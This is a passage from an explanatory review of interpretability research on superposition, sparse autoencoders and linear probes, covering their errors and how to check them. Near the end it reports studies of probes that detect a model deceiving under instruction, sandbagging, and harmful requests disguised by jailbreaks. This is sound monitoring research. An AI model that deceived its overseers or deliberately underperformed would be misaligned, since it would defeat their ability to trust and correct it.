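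A later model by Braun and colleagues appeared to be a clearer example because it seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a flaw in the task. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, adding small amounts of other inputs to the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it, so the low loss was not evidence that 50 neurons had computed 100 functions.

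The dispute is unresolved, because *Compressed computation under L loss is likely computation in superposition* argues that the same kind of model does compute in superposition when trained with a different loss. The choice of loss can matter because one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but if the loss uses fourth powers, the single large error adds a hundred times as much to the loss as the small ones combined. Such a loss favours computing every function roughly over ignoring some of them.

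Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the AND task and found a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues had designed. Instead of reading a small subset, each neuron read every input, with one of two weights that were typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For a given pair of inputs x and y, this produces four groups of neurons. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference, their outputs are

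- A = ReLU(0.1x + 0.1y + 0.05)
- B1 = ReLU(0.1x − 0.25y + 0.05)
- B2 = ReLU(−0.25x + 0.1y + 0.05)
- C = ReLU(−0.25x − 0.25y + 0.05)

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) then equals the AND for all four binary inputs. Newgas did not test graded inputs, but the same formula handles them better than ReLU(x + y − 1) does. It returns 0 whenever one input is absent, 0.2 when both are 0.2, and 0.6 when both are 0.5. The earlier construction loses weak values, but this example shows that an AND doesn't have to. Interference from other inputs would still add noise to the result.

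Newgas's network had only one layer of neurons, and its inputs did not overlap. In preliminary experiments for "Circuits in Superposition 2", one-layer networks also failed to connect circuits to small subsets of neurons, but they succeeded once the inputs contained noise like that in a deeper layer. The dense solution may therefore be a poor guide to how deep networks compute.

### Do language models suppress small errors?

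If language models correct errors, small changes to their activations should have little effect on later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this in GPT-2. They found that real activations lie on plateaus, regions where a small change affects the output less than expected. They also found that changes towards another real activation had larger effects than changes in random directions. They later lost confidence in this last result because baseline effects might explain much of it.

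In *Activation Plateaus*, researchers gradually replaced one text's activation in GPT-2 Large with another's. In some cases the output hardly changed at first, then switched rapidly to the second text's output and stayed there. These plateaus disappeared when the researchers fixed the outputs of the MLP blocks, which contain each layer's neurons, but not when they fixed the attention outputs. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm's rescaling does not explain them.

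Janiak and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, found that these plateaus, which they call stable regions, are much larger than the regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear. They also found that stable regions, unlike the linear ones, correspond to differences in meaning.

Plateaus are only weak evidence of error correction in superposition, because any model that gives the same answer to similar inputs might have them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore tested the more specific prediction that a push along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally large push along a mixture of features. Suppose error correction removes any change smaller than 0.8 in a feature's reading. A push of length 1 along one feature's direction exceeds this cutoff, but a push of the same length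 split equally between two perpendicular feature directions changes each reading by only 0.71, so error correction removes both changes.

This pattern appeared in several models for directions obtained by comparing contrasting activations, and more weakly for sparse autoencoder directions. It did not appear for random directions or for principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). In a toy model with known features, the effect weakened as the tested directions moved away from the true feature directions. These results are better evidence that the models treat feature directions differently from others, but they don't show that the suppressed changes would otherwise have been interference.

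These experiments do not separate binary from graded features, but comparing the two would be informative. If a layer rounds a value, its response should plateau in places as the activation moves along that value's direction, rather than changing with every small step as it would if the layer preserved gradations. The step-like response between weekdays described earlier looks like rounding, but the roughly even response to steering in the persona experiments does not, so models may round some values and preserve others.

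### Interference weights

Overlap also creates spurious connections between features in different layers. Suppose a network passes the features "dog" and "piano" to the next layer through a shared space in which their directions have a dot product of 0.3. The weights that connect "dog" to itself also connect "piano" to "dog" with a strength of 0.3. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. These weights affect the network's output, but they usually increase the loss or leave it unchanged, and they would serve no purpose in a network with enough dimensions.

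The three Anthropic researchers reinterpreted the earlier toy model as a network that passes each feature to itself, and trained two copies with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and many useful connections of different strengths, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size alone could not distinguish them.

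Removing each connection in turn and measuring the change in loss would separate them better, but a model with millions of features has too many pairs to test this way. So Olah and colleagues compared measures that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect and how often it has an effect. These measures looked promising for finding the connections that reduce the loss most, though the researchers call all their results very preliminary.

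Concepts inferred from weak cues are difficult because their useful weights are small. In the earlier example with 400 cues, an average French text contains 80 more cues than an average other text, so a weight of 0.0125 per cue makes their totals differ by 1. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036, so most interference weights would be larger than any cue's weight. A researcher who discarded small weights would remove all the evidence for French and keep thousands of meaningless connections. Measures based on how often a connection has an effect might do better, since the cues are common, but Olah and colleagues did not test them on a feature built from hundreds of small weights.

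## Reading graded features with probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to use a model's activations to estimate how strongly it represents a text as French. A probe needs labelled examples of a named property, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without labels and computes a strength for each one. Researchers usually test both tools on yes-or-no questions, and a tool can do well on these even if its estimates of a graded value have large errors.

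### From an activation vector to latent strengths

An SAE's encoder computes the strength of latent i from the activation vector x as

fi = ReLU(ei · x + bi)

where ei is the direction along which the latent reads and bi is a bias. The decoder multiplies each strength by the latent's writing direction, di, and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction x̂. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

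(squared length of x − x̂) + λ × (the sum, over every latent i, of fi |di|)

The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, so training pushes most strengths to zero. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of up to 34 million. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents may miss up to 35% of it.

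The encoder is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so a latent's strength includes interference, and a negative bias erases low values as it did in the pentagon. The penalty adds an error of its own, called shrinkage. Suppose the activation vector contains a single feature with value a along a direction of length 1, and one latent writes along that direction with strength s. The loss is then

(a − s)² + λs

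The slope of the loss with respect to s is −2(a − s) + λ, which is zero when s = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the loss rises as s increases from 0, so the best strength is 0. With λ = 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.9, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and any value below 0.1 becomes 0. An encoder with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.1 produces these strengths.

When only one latent is active, adding 0.1 to its strength restores any value above the cutoff, but the right correction changes when others are active. If two active latents have directions with a dot product of μ, the strengths that minimize the loss are each too low by λ/(2(1 + μ)). This is 0.08 when μ is 0.3 and 0.14 when μ is −0.3, so the same value can have different strengths in different texts.

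### Merged and split features

The penalty also affects which latents the SAE learns. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and often occur together. The SAE can use a separate latent for each, or a single latent whose direction is halfway between theirs. With λ = 0.2, if A is 0.7 and B is 0.5, the single latent has the lower loss, 0.18 against 0.22. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.4, separate latents are slightly better. Features that usually occur together at similar strengths therefore tend to merge, and the merged latent preserves their sum but not their difference.

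A large SAE may learn separate latents for feature A, feature B and their combination. The latent for A can then stay at zero when both features are present, because the combined latent already includes A's direction. This is a form of feature absorption, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind list among the known flaws of SAEs in a 2025 progress report. For instance, a latent for French might stay at zero on "de la" because a latent for that phrase includes the French direction, so the zero is not evidence that the text isn't French.

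An SAE can also split one feature among several latents, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE that does this can still score well on standard evaluations. The ten latents for ranges of character counts are one example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports another possible case, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On a French translation of the text, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE may have split a shared concept by language, or the model may represent the two phrases separately.

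### Gated, JumpReLU and top-k designs

Shrinkage arises because a single number determines both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use two numbers instead. One, the gate, determines whether the latent is active, and the other gives its strength. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the formula. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An additional loss term keeps the gate values informative by rewarding those that could reconstruct the activations by themselves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method solves shrinkage in typical settings and needs half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

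For each latent, a JumpReLU encoder takes one reading and returns it unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and 0 otherwise. This avoids the usual tradeoff with a negative bias, which has to lower every true value to remove false ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) credits the design with better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

A top-k encoder keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so nothing pulls the surviving strengths down, and researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ. However, whether a weak value survives now depends on how many stronger latents are active on the same token. The table compares the designs for an isolated feature:

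| True value | ReLU, λ = 0.2 | Gated or JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 | Top-k, weakest survivor at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All of these designs still discard the lowest values. They can also merge features, since one merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 by training probes on their latents. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

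### What a weak activation means

Even an accurately measured activation strength needs interpreting. Templeton and colleagues chose four latents with straightforward meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (the text is unrelated to the latent's description) to 3 (the description clearly fits the text). Strong activations all matched their descriptions well, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The bridge latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

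Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for weak activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may also have separated the features badly, the description may be slightly wrong, or the model's own features may interfere with each other. They also found that setting weak activations to zero could improve the match between a feature and its description without much loss of reconstruction accuracy. This suggests that weak activations contribute little to the reconstruction, but it does not identify their cause.

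If strength expresses confidence, weak activations should match less often even without interference. Suppose a latent's strength equals the log-odds of French in the earlier example with 25 cues, with negative values set to zero. A text with 13 cues then activates the latent weakly, and 40% of such texts are not French, compared with 12% of texts with 15 cues. A grader who knew the true language would record many failures at low strengths, even though the latent represented the log-odds correctly.

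Researchers could distinguish confidence from interference by holding the evidence for French constant while varying an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the French feature's. Any change in the French feature's strength would then come from interference. None of the studies described here does this, but replacing strengths with on or off values tests whether the strengths carry any useful information.

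Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced every active latent to have a strength of 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input, and trained them on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were at least as good as those for ordinary latents, but the reconstructions were worse, and substituting them into SmolLM2 increased its loss more. The exact strengths therefore carried information about the activations.

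The on-off versions also had more latents that were active very often, some on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent in the layer the researchers examined was active on more than 10%. These frequent latents were hard to describe, and when the researchers weighted the scores by frequency, ordinary latents scored slightly higher. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the on-off version scored higher even with weighting, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two prediction tasks.

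Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information from weak activations moved into the frequent latents. Those latents could encode it like the digits of a binary number. For example, three on-off latents that write 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 along the same direction can reproduce eight levels of a graded value. If the levels are equally common, each latent is active on half the inputs. The latent that writes 0.125 turns on at every second level, so it would be hard to describe in words, even though the value the three encode together may be meaningful.

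How much is lost by removing strengths may depend on the method. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different training objective and reports no significant increase in reconstruction error over its baselines, and fewer dense latents than an SAE. Quirke and colleagues nevertheless suggest mixing binary and continuous latents, since only some concepts vary by degree.

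### Probes and diffuse concepts

A linear probe can pool many weak signals. If w is the probe's weight vector and the SAE's reconstruction is accurate, the probe's reading is approximately a constant plus

the sum, over every latent i, of fi (w · di)

A hundred latents can therefore each contribute a little. If each were as informative as one of the cues for French in the earlier example, and as independent of the others, a probe that used all 100 would misclassify about 2% of texts, compared with 21% for a probe that used only 16.

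Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe on the full activations with sparse autoencoder latents for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, including harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and harmless ones that contained alarming text, then tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new disguises. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones.

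Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had lost relevant information, and the limit on the number of latents was only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues do not establish whether the model has a feature for harmful intent that the SAE missed, or whether the probe detects harmful intent by combining many other features.

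Other studies also find concepts that no single latent captures. According to *PoolBench* (2026), a few latents account for most of the activity on concepts such as academic tone, while causation and the density of negations are spread over many. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the paper's tests for that task.

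The broadest comparison, by Kantamneni and colleagues, covers 113 yes-or-no datasets, again with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They then used validation data to choose between these probes and five standard methods. The SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not improve the average score when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the SAE probes did no better when labels were noisy or the type of text changed.

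An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also found one when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation in the prompt and the ordinary probes used only the last token. The SAE probes then won on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when they also used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could combine tokens too, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

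SAE latents have still shown an advantage in some narrower tests. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did, but the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) considers a task with no unsafe training examples, so an ordinary probe can't be trained. Switching one anomaly detector's input from raw activations to SAE latents raised its mean AUC from 0.692 to 0.806.

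A latent may predict a concept well by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes on a few latents remained accurate even when core parts of the SAE kept their random initial values. With tens of thousands of latents, there will be some that match almost any given concept. Similarly, eight random neurons scored surprisingly well in experiments by Gurnee and colleagues.

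### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe can be accurate without reading anything the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

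The researchers then removed groups of latents from the activations. Removing 16 that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing a group of equal size that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, although it shifted the probe's reading far more. Removing random groups changed 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time.

The difference between the groups is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose the shared latents for their expected effect on the answer. The probe ranking also did not account for how active each latent was, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. When the researchers took activity into account, removing 16 latents chosen for the probe changed 17.6% of answers. The study gives good evidence that a probe's weights do not identify what the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model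 does not use most of what the probe reads.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that a value lies along one direction, as the examples of character counts and the half circle showed. To look for other directions, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe succeeds, the information was not confined to one direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses this method for categories of harmful requests.

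If the new probe fails, the value may still be stored along a curve. On the half circle, the best linear probe for the value uses only the horizontal coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the vertical one, which is the same for 0.2 and 0.8. A second linear probe therefore explains none of the variance in the value, although the vertical coordinate still shows how far the value is from the middle.

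A linear probe's poor performance is equally weak evidence that the information is absent. When two sparse features are stored in opposite directions, a linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. The probe may also be applied to the wrong token or, as in the Othello case, trained on the wrong version of the property.

Unrepresentative training data can also cause a probe to fail. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, but only 0.606 on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, so those directions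 contained the information that the first probe missed.

Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from each test to choose 8 to 15 of these directions on average, but still trained the probe on role-playing data. The resulting probe performed nearly as well as the probes trained on the test data. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing scenarios, although the researchers did not test this by intervening on the model.

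### Checking a probe score

Calibration is the first thing to check if a score is meant to express a degree. A score of 80% is calibrated if the concept is present in 80% of the texts that receive it. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were squared. The simplest test is to group texts by score and count how often the concept is present in each group. With 100 texts in a group, a measured rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

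The test texts should resemble those on which the probe will be used. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a dataset in which half the texts are positive, but only 1% are positive in use. A score of 90% then corresponds to a probability of about 8%, even if the concept looks the same in both settings. A calibrated score also gives only the probability that the concept is present. To measure a quantity, such as how angry a text is, users need texts with known intermediate amounts, since the score of a probe trained on clear cases may rise too steeply between them.

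Users should also check whether other topics affect the score. Training can build interference from correlated features into a probe because these features help predict one another, as "December" helped predict "Christmas" for Prieto and colleagues. The correlated feature can be trivial. In a dataset of human and AI writing that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. Smith and colleagues had to standardise the formatting of their prompts for a similar reason.

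For a French probe, one could compare scores on French and English texts about cooking and about law. If the cooking texts score 0.3 higher than the law texts in both languages, a cutoff may still separate French from English, but a difference of 0.3 between two texts might reflect only their subjects. Comparisons between texts on the same subject would still be valid.

An intervention can show whether the model uses the value. Researchers can move the activation forward and backward along the probe's direction in small steps, from several starting values, and see whether the output changes steadily. The activation should stay within the range found in ordinary text. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This result shows that the direction can influence the output, but not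 whether the model distinguishes a weak association with the bridge from a moderate one.

Equally large pushes in random directions help show whether the effect is specific to the tested direction. Outputs unrelated to the concept should also change little. If pushing along the tested direction has no effect, the model may still use the concept through other directions, as the largest Pythia model may do for French.
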